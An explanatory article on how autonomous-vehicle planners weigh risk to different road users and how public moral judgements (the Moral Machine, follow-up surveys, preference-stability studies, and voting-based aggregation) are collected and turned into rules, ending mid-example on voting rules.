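# Encoding ethical preferences in autonomous vehicles, and whether the resulting choices can be trusted

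## How an automated car comes to make an ethical choice

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, while it is on. It controls the car's speed, when it brakes and how much room it leaves a pedestrian, and these choices affect how much danger each person nearby faces. Human drivers make the same choices, mostly by instinct in an emergency. A manufacturer has to make them in advance, and every car running the same software repeats them, which is why bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, writes of an "automated morality" that spreads faster than any one driver's habits could.

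Researchers have built experimental systems that base ethical choices on people's moral judgements or on weights that designers set. A few seconds of driving are enough to show where such a judgement can affect the car's decisions.

### From sensors to a path

A driverless car with one passenger is travelling down a one-way street at 40 km/h. A cyclist rides alongside on the right. A child steps out from between two parked cars on the left.

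Perception software turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. If it misses the child, no later stage can take her into account. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go. The child might stop, run on or turn back, so a single predicted path is not enough. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network for this step. The network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a two-dimensional bell curve of possible positions around it. The software then calculates a probability of collision from that spread and the car's own planned positions.

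The driving software's motion planner then compares possible paths and picks one. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built generates many candidate paths, sorts them into four levels of validity and keeps only those in the highest level that contains any. Validity depends partly on a risk limit. For example, the planner may not overtake a cyclist on a path that exceeds the limit if it can stay behind instead. From the remaining paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest score. Control software turns that path into steering and braking for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

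The Korean journalist 설 (2026), in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, describes an industry shift from software with separate perception, decision and control stages to "end-to-end" designs, in which one connected AI system goes from sensor data to a driving path and then to the controls. An engineer can find a moral weight by reading a written formula, but in an end-to-end network any such weight may be spread across millions of learned parameters.

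### How the cost function ranks people

The score comes from a cost function, a formula that gives each path a number, and the planner prefers low numbers. For ordinary driving, Geisslinger and colleagues add up three parts:

J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

The mobility cost is lower for paths that reach the destination sooner. The comfort cost penalises hard acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration. When no path passes the validity tests, the planner ignores both costs and minimises only the risk cost.

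Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would cause. Severity runs from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate it from the two parties' speeds and masses, the angle between them and the area of impact. They deliberately leave out age and gender.

This example applies the formula to the street scene, using invented numbers. Suppose the planner has found only three paths. The car can brake in its lane, brake while edging right towards the cyclist, or steer left into the parked cars before it reaches the child. Each entry in the first three columns is a probability times a harm. The child's harm figure is higher than the cyclist's because the car would hit her head-on but only graze the cyclist. Her age does not affect the figure.

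| Path | Risk to child | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Child and cyclist | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Brake and edge right | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010 | 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032 | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Steer into parked cars | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010 | 0 | 0.80 × 0.06 = 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.058 |

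The path the car chooses depends on whose risk the planner counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines three versions of the risk cost for the same planner: an egoistic cost that counts only the risk to the car itself, an altruistic cost that counts only the risk the car imposes on others, and a collective cost that counts both equally. On the numbers above, with the same sensors, predictions and physics in each case, the egoistic cost selects braking in lane (0.001), and the child bears most of the danger. The collective cost selects edging right (0.044), and the cyclist bears most of it. The altruistic cost selects steering into the parked vehicles (0.010), which shifts the danger to the passenger.

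An earlier prototype, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), uses an approach close to the collective one. It assigns a risk value to every road user on every path and adds a term for overall risk to an existing cost function. Counting everyone equally is a moral position too, though it may look neutral, and designers can depart from it. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, discount the risk of a road user who breaks the traffic rules. If the child had stepped out illegally and the discount were one half, the collective cost of braking in lane would fall to 0.030 and that of edging right to 0.039. The car would then stay in its lane, shifting the danger back to the child.

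An automated car makes ethical choices in ordinary driving, not only in emergencies. For example, its planner routinely chooses how much room to leave when passing a cyclist. As bidt points out, leaving less room raises both the probability of a collision and the expected harm to the cyclist.

### Crash dilemmas and the trolley problem

In the street scene, everyone may still escape unhurt, but in a crash dilemma every available action harms someone, and the system's choice determines who. The probabilities in the formula all become one, so the system has only the harms to compare. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a European Commission expert group therefore treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. Researchers disagree about whether such dilemmas occur often enough in real traffic to guide design.

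These dilemmas are modelled on one that the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967, in an essay on abortion. A tram is out of control, and all its driver can do is choose between two tracks. There are five workmen on the first and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track he chooses. Most people would have the driver steer towards the one man. Foot asked why the same people would not let a judge frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five. She proposed that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will harm somebody whatever he does, so he should harm as few people as possible, whereas the judge would harm one man in order to rescue others.

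The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the trolley problem its name and made it harder. She put a bystander next to the track, with a switch. The bystander harms nobody by standing still, so Foot's proposal seems to forbid touching the switch, and yet most people think that turning the trolley is permissible. Most of them also think it wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's way, although that too costs one life and saves five. Thomson spent decades looking for a principle to fit these verdicts. In 2008 she gave up one of them and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. (An automated car is in some ways closer to Foot's driver than to the bystander, since its own motion does the harm on any path that ends in a collision.)

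Her conclusion differs from most people's answer to the question, but the survey results do not refute it. A moral preference is a person's judgement that one outcome of a dilemma is more acceptable than another. Psychologists can measure that preference even if the person cannot defend it. A moral principle is a general claim about what anyone ought to do, and whoever proposes one should give reasons that hold across cases.

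Public preferences can easily conflict with the rules for automated vehicles over age. A survey may well find that most people would save a child before an adult. But ethical guidelines and laws already prohibit automated vehicles from making decisions based on personal characteristics, according to bidt, which cites the German Road Traffic Act and the German ethics code for automated driving.

### Ways to put a moral judgement into software

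Researchers have tried several ways to turn moral views into driving decisions. They can ask the public to judge dilemmas, as the Moral Machine website did on a very large scale. They then fit a preference model (a formula or network that scores any outcome) to the answers and combine many people's preferences into one collective choice, a step called aggregation. They can also train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score behaviour, and use its scores to train another system. They can weight the risks to different people in the motion planner's cost function. Or they can write fixed rules that no score may override, such as a ban on mounting the pavement.

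### Driverless cars in late 2026

These questions matter in practice because robotaxis already operate in some cities, as Domonoske and Schmitz (2026) reported in August in *Are robotaxis finally here?*. The largest American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that it served 15 US cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, some of which cover a whole metropolitan region. Tesla offers rides with no safety monitor on board in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), but the driving software in the cars it sells to private owners still needs a driver's constant supervision, as 설 points out. Robocab Radar, the tracking site that published *Driverless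 taxis in Los Angeles* (2026), also lists paid driverless rides from Zoox and Motional in Las Vegas.

Outside the United States, the Chinese company Baidu runs its Apollo Go taxis without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai and is testing them in London and Hong Kong. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives a total of 30 cities, which appears to include test sites.

Authorities have so far dealt with more basic concerns than whom a car should spare. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November because its cars kept driving into active construction zones, Paoletto reported, and the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. A United Nations forum has approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules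 clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

In its blog posts from the autumn of 2026, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and mentions a formal safety review before deployment, but it says nothing about public views on whom a car should spare. That omission is weak evidence about whether Waymo's planner uses a model of those views, and no evidence about its competitors' planners. Geisslinger and colleagues published the formula and code for their planner, so others can inspect it, but it is a research prototype that they tested in simulation.

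### Three questions of trust

If a manufacturer did install a model of public preferences, a cyclist sharing the road with the car could reasonably ask whether the car follows it. In the example above, the car steers towards the cyclist under the collective cost because the prediction software put the chance of hitting the child, if the car brakes in lane, at 10%. An estimate of 5% would cut the total for braking in lane from 0.055 to 0.030 and reverse the choice. The discount for rule-breaking also cut the total to 0.030 and reversed the choice. Neither watching the car's movements nor testing the whole car on the road can therefore distinguish a forecasting error from a moral judgement.

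The car's model of ethical preferences may not reflect what people think. People's judgments about trolley cases change with details that seem morally irrelevant. Surveys also tend to describe outcomes as certain, while a car's planner works with probabilities. Someone who says they would save a child from certain death hasn't said how much extra danger to a cyclist they would accept to avoid a 10% chance of hitting the child. People also disagree, so a single formula for everyone will conflict with some people's views.

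Finally, she could ask whether any of this justifies the choice. Even if the car followed its model exactly and the model matched public opinion perfectly, she could still object that a majority had no right to assign the danger to her. The natural reply is that somebody has to set the weights, and the public has a better claim to do so than a team of engineers. Geisslinger and colleagues lean toward this view. They gave their principles equal weights in the simulations and left the real values to a social consensus among all road users, which requires much broader agreement than a majority.

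## Collecting people's moral judgements, and how reliable they are

The largest collection of public judgements about crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers wanted to vary nine features of an accident at once, but an ordinary survey has enough respondents for only two or three. They made the site more like a game than a survey, hoping it would go viral, and they report more than 2.3 million participants.

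### Thirteen dilemmas in a session

A visitor to the site saw two pictures of the same accident, in which a driverless car's brakes had suddenly failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. A button brought up a written description of the characters and what happened to them. Visitors could not answer that they had no preference, or that the car should ignore who the people were.

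In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. A visitor who clicks on "stay" might want to save the younger group, hold the pedestrians responsible for crossing on red, protect passengers, or keep the car from swerving. Researchers cannot separate these motives using a single click, but they can by comparing millions of clicks on varied dilemmas.

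The software put one to five characters on each side, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute, and the other was entirely random. In those twelve, the two groups differed in the attribute being tested and otherwise matched closely. For an age dilemma, the software paired each younger character with an older one of the same gender. For a number dilemma, it put the same group on both sides and added characters to one.

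Three more attributes varied at random in each of the twelve dilemmas: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine attributes give about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor almost never saw the same one twice. This variety helps to separate the attributes' effects, but it also means that the data cannot show whether a visitor would answer the same dilemma the same way again.

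After the thirteenth dilemma, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with other people's. Visitors could share this summary on social media, play again or fill in a survey about themselves.

### From clicks to an average effect

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance that people spare a group when one attribute of the group changes and the others vary at random. Political scientists use the same method to measure how much a candidate's age or education matters to voters. For age, the formula is:

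AMCE(age) = average over all situations of [P(spared if young) − P(spared if elderly)]

A small table with invented numbers is enough to calculate one. Suppose every dilemma sets children against elderly people and only the crossing signals vary. Each entry in the middle columns is the share of answers that spare the group.

| Situation of the group | Children | Elderly people | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
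| No crossing signals | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Crosses legally, other group illegally | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Crosses illegally, other group legally | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second row compares children who cross legally with elderly people who cross legally, each facing a group that crosses illegally. The children's chance of being spared is 0.90 and the elderly people's is 0.45, a difference of 0.45. The average of the three differences is 0.50, which is the AMCE for age. The same table gives an AMCE of 0.35 for obeying the law, because crossing legally instead of illegally raises the children's chance by 0.35 (0.90 − 0.55) and the elderly people's by the same amount (0.45 − 0.10). In this invented public, age therefore counts for more than obeying the law.

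The real site showed scenes without signals more often than scenes with them. If half of the invented answers came from scenes without signals, a plain average would give 0.525 instead of 0.50. Awad and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers so that the mix of scenes shown did not affect the result.

An average can hide the cases that matter most to a designer. When the children cross illegally and the elderly people cross legally, the invented public spares the children only 55% of the time. A programmer who knew only that the AMCE for age was 0.50 would expect a much stronger preference for sparing the children.

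The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the researchers compare. The main analysis covers only dilemmas in which the two groups differ, such as young against elderly. The site later added a few dilemmas in which the groups were alike, so age could not influence the choice. Awad and colleagues expect that giving those dilemmas equal weight would halve the AMCEs for age, gender, fitness, status and species. AMCEs can therefore rank attributes within one experiment, but a designer cannot use them directly as weights in a cost function, for example to set the value of a child's life.

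### What the visitors preferred

Awad and colleagues found the strongest preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Each dilemma spares exactly one of two groups, so the AMCE of 0.49 for age means that visitors saved the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06, or roughly 53% against 47%. The other five preferences, from strongest to weakest, favoured people who cross legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers.

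A figure of 75% does not show how many people hold a preference. The AMCE is the same whether three-quarters of visitors always save the young and the rest always save the elderly, or every visitor saves the young three times out of four. The public is divided only in the first case.

The random dilemmas let the team compare single characters. Visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they were less likely to spare the criminal than the dog. They spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often than a lone adult. These gaps are small compared with the AMCE for age, probably because the other side in a random dilemma could hold up to five characters of any kind, and the number of characters often determined the choice.

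Nearly half a million visitors completed the survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues checked whether age, gender, education, income, politics or religion changed the preferences, and found only small effects. None of the six reversed any preference. For example, women had a stronger preference for saving women than men had, but men also preferred to save women.

### Three clusters of countries

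Nationality made more difference. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine AMCEs. They rescaled each AMCE to show how far a country lay from the international average. An algorithm then merged the most similar countries into groups, merged those groups into larger ones, and so on. Three large clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Examples | Differences from the other clusters |
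|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | No single preference stands out as strongly as in the other two |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, people of higher status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

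All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same degree.

To check whether the clusters were an accident of the algorithm, the team cut the same clustering tree into nine groups and compared them with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists draw from surveys of values. About 59% of countries fell into a group in which their own cultural region was the most common. The match is loose, but far better than any from 1,000 random groupings. The clusters also appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation probably did not create them.

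Some of the differences correlate with social conditions. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally, and visitors from countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues don't claim that these conditions cause the differences.

The rescaling can make countries look further apart than they are. A country far below the average on age may still favour the young. Most national AMCEs for age lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, which means that visitors saved the younger group about 70% of the time in countries at the lower end and about 80% at the upper end. A car that followed local opinion would rarely have to reverse its preference between young and old when it crossed a border. It might have to change how strongly it favours the young, for instance when saving one child would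 mean the deaths of two elderly people.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves by visiting a site they had heard of. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Hundreds of thousands of respondents came from some countries and barely a hundred from others, so the worldwide averages give more weight to countries such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France.

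A very large sample does not remove this kind of bias. The standard error for age, 0.0008, shows how precisely the site measured its own visitors, not how far they differ from everyone else.

Awad and colleagues checked whether an unrepresentative sample had skewed their results for the United States. They sorted their American respondents by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented on the site compared with census data. The strong preferences hardly changed, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. However, this correction assumes that people who choose to play the online game think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who don't. The team did not repeat the test for the other 129 countries.

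They also suggest that their sample resembles the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That may be useful to a company looking for customers, but it is less relevant to the cyclist in the earlier street scene, who bears some of the risk whether or not she is interested in the technology.

### A third option: equal treatment

The Moral Machine website made visitors click on one of two pictures, even if they believed that a car should ignore gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this forced choice produced some of the inequality the site reported. They point out that a site that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias in the totals, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

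They tested the idea on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each country's population. Participants read questions about general policy, one attribute at a time, instead of looking at pictures. A random half had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, so neither the simpler method nor the different sample had changed the pattern. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives" of the two groups equally, and most of them did. On gender, 87.7% of the first half chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second half chose equal treatment.

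In the same journal, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording made the third answer more attractive, because the first two mention killing and the third does not. They suggested an equally accurate wording for the third answer, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who did. But Awad and colleagues noticed that support for equality had dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

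They also had unpublished data of their own. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to explain their choices saw nine sliders, one for each attribute. Each slider ran between two opposing preferences, such as "save the young" and "save the elderly", with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving, but not for age, species, number of lives or obeying the law, where people kept a clear preference. The two methods plainly disagreed only on status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

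The slider responses are weaker evidence for the Moral Machine's results than one would expect from the number of people who used them. The site estimated each slider's starting position from the user's own forced choices, and a starting position tends to influence where people stop. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but someone who moves a slider may still stop short of the midpoint because of where it started.

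The answer "treat them equally" also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it only rules out certain reasons, such as the victims' gender. If a car with failed brakes is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it still needs a rule, such as staying on course, picking at random, or alternating between men and women from one accident to the next. None of these rules favours either gender, but they can result in different people dying.

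They gave 102 people three versions of the third option, one for each rule. Participants chose an impartial rule 68% of the time overall. Staying on course was the most popular (76%), ahead of random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). Age again stood out, and most participants preferred to save the child. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, using the age figures that Paulo and colleagues quote from Bigman and Gray.

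| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the wording may not explain the whole decline. A majority supports ignoring gender in every version, but support for ignoring age falls below half once people read what the car would do. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that the public does not want cars to consider gender, but could get either answer on age by changing how the question is phrased.

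Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies ask different questions. The Moral Machine presents one accident at a time, while Bigman and Gray ask how all cars should behave. When they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, 89.9% chose the one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered personal features. Someone could choose to save the girl in a picture and, without contradiction, object to software that ranks people by age. The policy question is closer to the decision a manufacturer has to make, since the same software will run in every car.

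### Driving instead of answering

People might also act differently at the wheel from how they say they would in a questionnaire. In some earlier experiments on classic moral dilemmas, participants made very different choices in virtual reality than on paper, which led some researchers to suspect that moral judgement and moral action are separate. If so, a survey would measure only judgement.

In 2019, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues tested this for traffic in *How does the method change what we measure?*. Their 85 participants, mostly from the university in Osnabrück, drove towards two obstacles, which could be men, women, children, elderly people or animals, and chose which one to spare. About half wore a headset that placed them in the driver's seat and had around four seconds to change lanes. The others used an ordinary screen and had no time limit. Everyone saw one set of dilemmas as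 a realistic road and another as plain text.

A second experiment put 93 people in virtual reality and cut the time for some decisions to 1.2 seconds on the realistic road and 1.6 seconds with text. These limits are much closer to those of a real emergency and leave people little time to work out a principle.

The method made little difference to participants' choices, and the preference for the young persisted with the headset and under time pressure. Across all conditions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. These rates are not directly comparable with the Moral Machine's, because the obstacles appeared in different combinations, but both studies found preferences in the same direction.

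The experiment shows that a survey can replace a simulator when both ask people to pick a victim. It could not test Bigman and Gray's objection, because its participants also had no option to treat people equally. The closest option was to leave the car in its lane and let chance decide who was hit. Sütfeld and colleagues found some tendency to do this in their first experiment and no clear evidence of it in their second. In both, this tendency affected choices far less than the victims' age did. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, staying on course was the most popular impartial rule. People seem more willing to endorse that rule than to follow it when a child is in the lane ahead.

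Participants wearing a headset also know that nobody will die. Most of them were students in their early twenties, so the results may not hold for older drivers. They were driving the car themselves, whereas someone judging an automated car decides what a machine should do to others.

### Asking the same question again

Every result so far rests on answers that people gave once. If someone would choose differently a week later, their first answer is a poor guide to what they want. The Moral Machine offers only indirect evidence on whether people's answers are stable. The AMCEs hardly changed between the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, so visitors' average preferences were stable over a few minutes, but individuals could still have changed their answers in opposite directions that cancelled out.

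Studies that ask people the same driving dilemmas more than once are hard to find. The two most detailed studies of whether such moral choices stay stable over time both concern kidney transplants. Participants compare two patients and decide who should get the only available organ. As in the Moral Machine, the two candidates are described by several attributes and a life is at stake, but the setting is a hospital rather than a road.

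Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Three of these pairs were easy, with more than 90% of participants agreeing on the answer, while the other three divided opinion.

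On the easy pairs in the larger experiment, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, cared for an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Answers to this pair split 53% to 47%, and the average participant chose against their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Across the hard pairs in both experiments, this happened roughly 10 to 18% of the time.

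Accidental selections don't explain these changes. In the larger experiment, participants had to confirm each choice before continuing, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people and eight features per patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ. They analysed answers from the 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were evenly divided.

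The team also estimated how hard each case was for each participant. They used the participant's answers to the other cases to work out how much weight that participant gave each feature, then added up a score for each of the two patients. They treated a choice as hard when the two scores were close. Participants were less consistent on hard cases, and those who considered more features were less consistent overall.

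Keswani and colleagues excluded more than 800 people who had passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. If those who stayed were more conscientious, instability in the general public could be higher than 20%.

The nearest evidence to driving comes from trolley problems. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their answers about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. That range is close to the one for kidneys. They warn against applying trolley results to choices between two patients, because people seem to think differently about whether to act than about which of two people to help. A crash dilemma involves both, since the driver compares two groups and can choose to do nothing. Rates of 10 to 20% are therefore plausible for hard driving cases, but they have not been measured.

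### A change of mind or noise

Suppose two people judge the same case in five sessions. One answers A, A, B, B, B, and the other answers B, A, B, A, B. Both chose B three times out of five, so both score 60% for stability. Yet the first person may have thought it over and changed their mind after the second session, while the other person seems to be wavering.

The latest answers are the right ones to use for the person who changed their mind, because an average would include a view they have given up. For the person who wavers, the latest answer is no better than the others, so it makes more sense to combine all five and record that the preference for B is weak.

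The distinction also affects results for a whole population. If 80% of people prefer to save a child over an elderly person, the AMCE is 0.60. If everyone accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, 74% of answers will favour the child (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10) and the AMCE will fall to 0.48. Such random errors shrink every AMCE towards zero by the same proportion. Surveying more people will not correct this, since they make errors at the same rate, but a researcher who knows the error rate can.

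Now suppose that people make no errors, but half of those who preferred to save the elderly person come to prefer saving the child. The AMCE rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A survey that pooled equal numbers of old and new answers would report 0.70, which matches neither the public's earlier preferences nor its present ones. The remedy here is to ask again and drop the old answers.

When people's moral judgements change between sessions, it is hard to tell whether they are still forming a view or answering carelessly. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. This may be because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they had grown tired and started to skim, so it is unclear whether their later or earlier answers are better.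 The least consistent participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature, which could mean that they were answering carelessly or that they had not yet formed a view.

Researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. A participant who says "I decided that past crimes shouldn't count" has changed their mind, but one who cannot remember seeing the case before and is surprised by their earlier answer probably has not.

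Some people may also change their answers because they are forced to choose. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims but has to pick one has no stable answer to give, and so will look inconsistent. Neither kidney study let participants say that the claims were equal. In driving studies, including the equal-treatment option would be one way to find out how many of the people who change their answers are indifferent.

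Inconsistent answers affect any software that learns from them. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices. The networks mispredicted the least consistent participants' answers 16 percentage points more often than those of the most consistent. For the least consistent group, error rates usually rose with time since training. The sessions spanned only about two weeks, and the team expects larger changes over longer periods. A manufacturer that surveyed the public once would rely on those answers for as long as its cars stayed on the road.

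## Turning millions of answers into one rule by voting

A real crash would probably match none of the dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. A car meant to follow public opinion therefore needs a rule for cases nobody has judged. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) derived such a rule from the site's data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They fitted a small statistical model to each visitor's answers, then combined the models so that they could, in effect, vote on new dilemmas.

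The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons by asking many people to choose between two outcomes.
2. For each person, find the weights on an outcome's features that best explain their choices.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single set.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and pick the highest.

The first three steps happen long before any accident, so in an emergency the car only has to do a little arithmetic. Noothigattu and colleagues propose voting because ethicists have not agreed on principles that engineers could program. They would use it only for dilemmas that neither the car's technical options nor the law can resolve.

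### From clicks to weights

The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of victims, one for each character type, and another is the total. The last two show whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally.

Consider a simplified example with two features. The first is the number of people killed, and the second is 1 if they crossed illegally and 0 otherwise. Killing two illegal crossers is then (2, 1), and killing one passenger is (1, 0). Suppose a voter has the weights (−1.5, 0.5). Each death lowers an outcome's score by 1.5, and illegal crossing raises it by 0.5 because this voter minds the death of rule-breakers slightly less. Killing the two crossers scores −2.5, and killing the passenger scores −1.5. Higher scores are better here, unlike in a planner's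 cost function, so this voter would rather the passenger died.

People do not always choose the outcome they usually prefer. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which goes back to work by Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Frederick Mosteller in 1951, allows for this by adding random noise to each score before comparing them. If β stands for a voter's weights and x and z for the features of two outcomes, then:

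P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The dot means "multiply each weight by its feature and add the results", so the expression in brackets is the gap between the two scores. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns that gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The voter above has a gap of 1, so they would go against their usual choice about 16% of the time, which is within the range Boerstler and colleagues measured for hard kidney cases.

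To find a voter's weights, the software looks for the β that makes their actual answers most probable. If the voter chose x₁ over z₁, x₂ over z₂ and so on, it maximises the log-likelihood:

L(β) = log Φ(β · (x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β · (x₂ − z₂)) + … + log Φ(β · (xₙ − zₙ))

This function has no false peaks, so a computer can climb it efficiently even for a million voters.

Suppose someone has given only two answers. They would kill one person rather than two, and a pedestrian crossing illegally rather than one crossing legally. The weights (−1.5, 0.5) give these answers probabilities of 0.93 and 0.69, so the probability of both answers is 0.65. The weights (−0.5, −0.5) give both answers a probability of only 0.21, and the software would reject these weights.

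The weights (−3, 1) do better still, at 0.84, and larger multiples do even better. When one set of weights fits all of a visitor's answers, multiplying it by ten gives those answers a higher probability, so the search has no natural stopping point. With 23 features and only about 14 answers, this will happen to many visitors. Programmers can penalize large weights or stop the search early, but that choice affects how much each visitor counts when the weights are averaged.

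### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The third step produces one average set of weights for the whole public. Noothigattu and colleagues use these weights to define a summary Thurstone–Mosteller model. For any set of available outcomes, this summary model gives a probability to every possible ranking. They treat each probability as the share of an imaginary electorate that holds that ranking, so a probability of 0.2 represents 20% of the voters.

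An electorate still needs a voting rule, and rules can disagree. In this invented example, a car can brake, steer left or steer right:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Brake | Left | Right |
| 35% | Right | Left | Brake |
| 25% | Left | Right | Brake |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, selects braking. The Borda count gives an option points for its position in each ranking, here two for first place, one for second and none for third. Per 100 voters, left wins with 125 points, while right gets 95 and braking gets 80. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats in head-to-head votes. It also selects left, which beats braking by 60 to 40 and right by 65 to 35.

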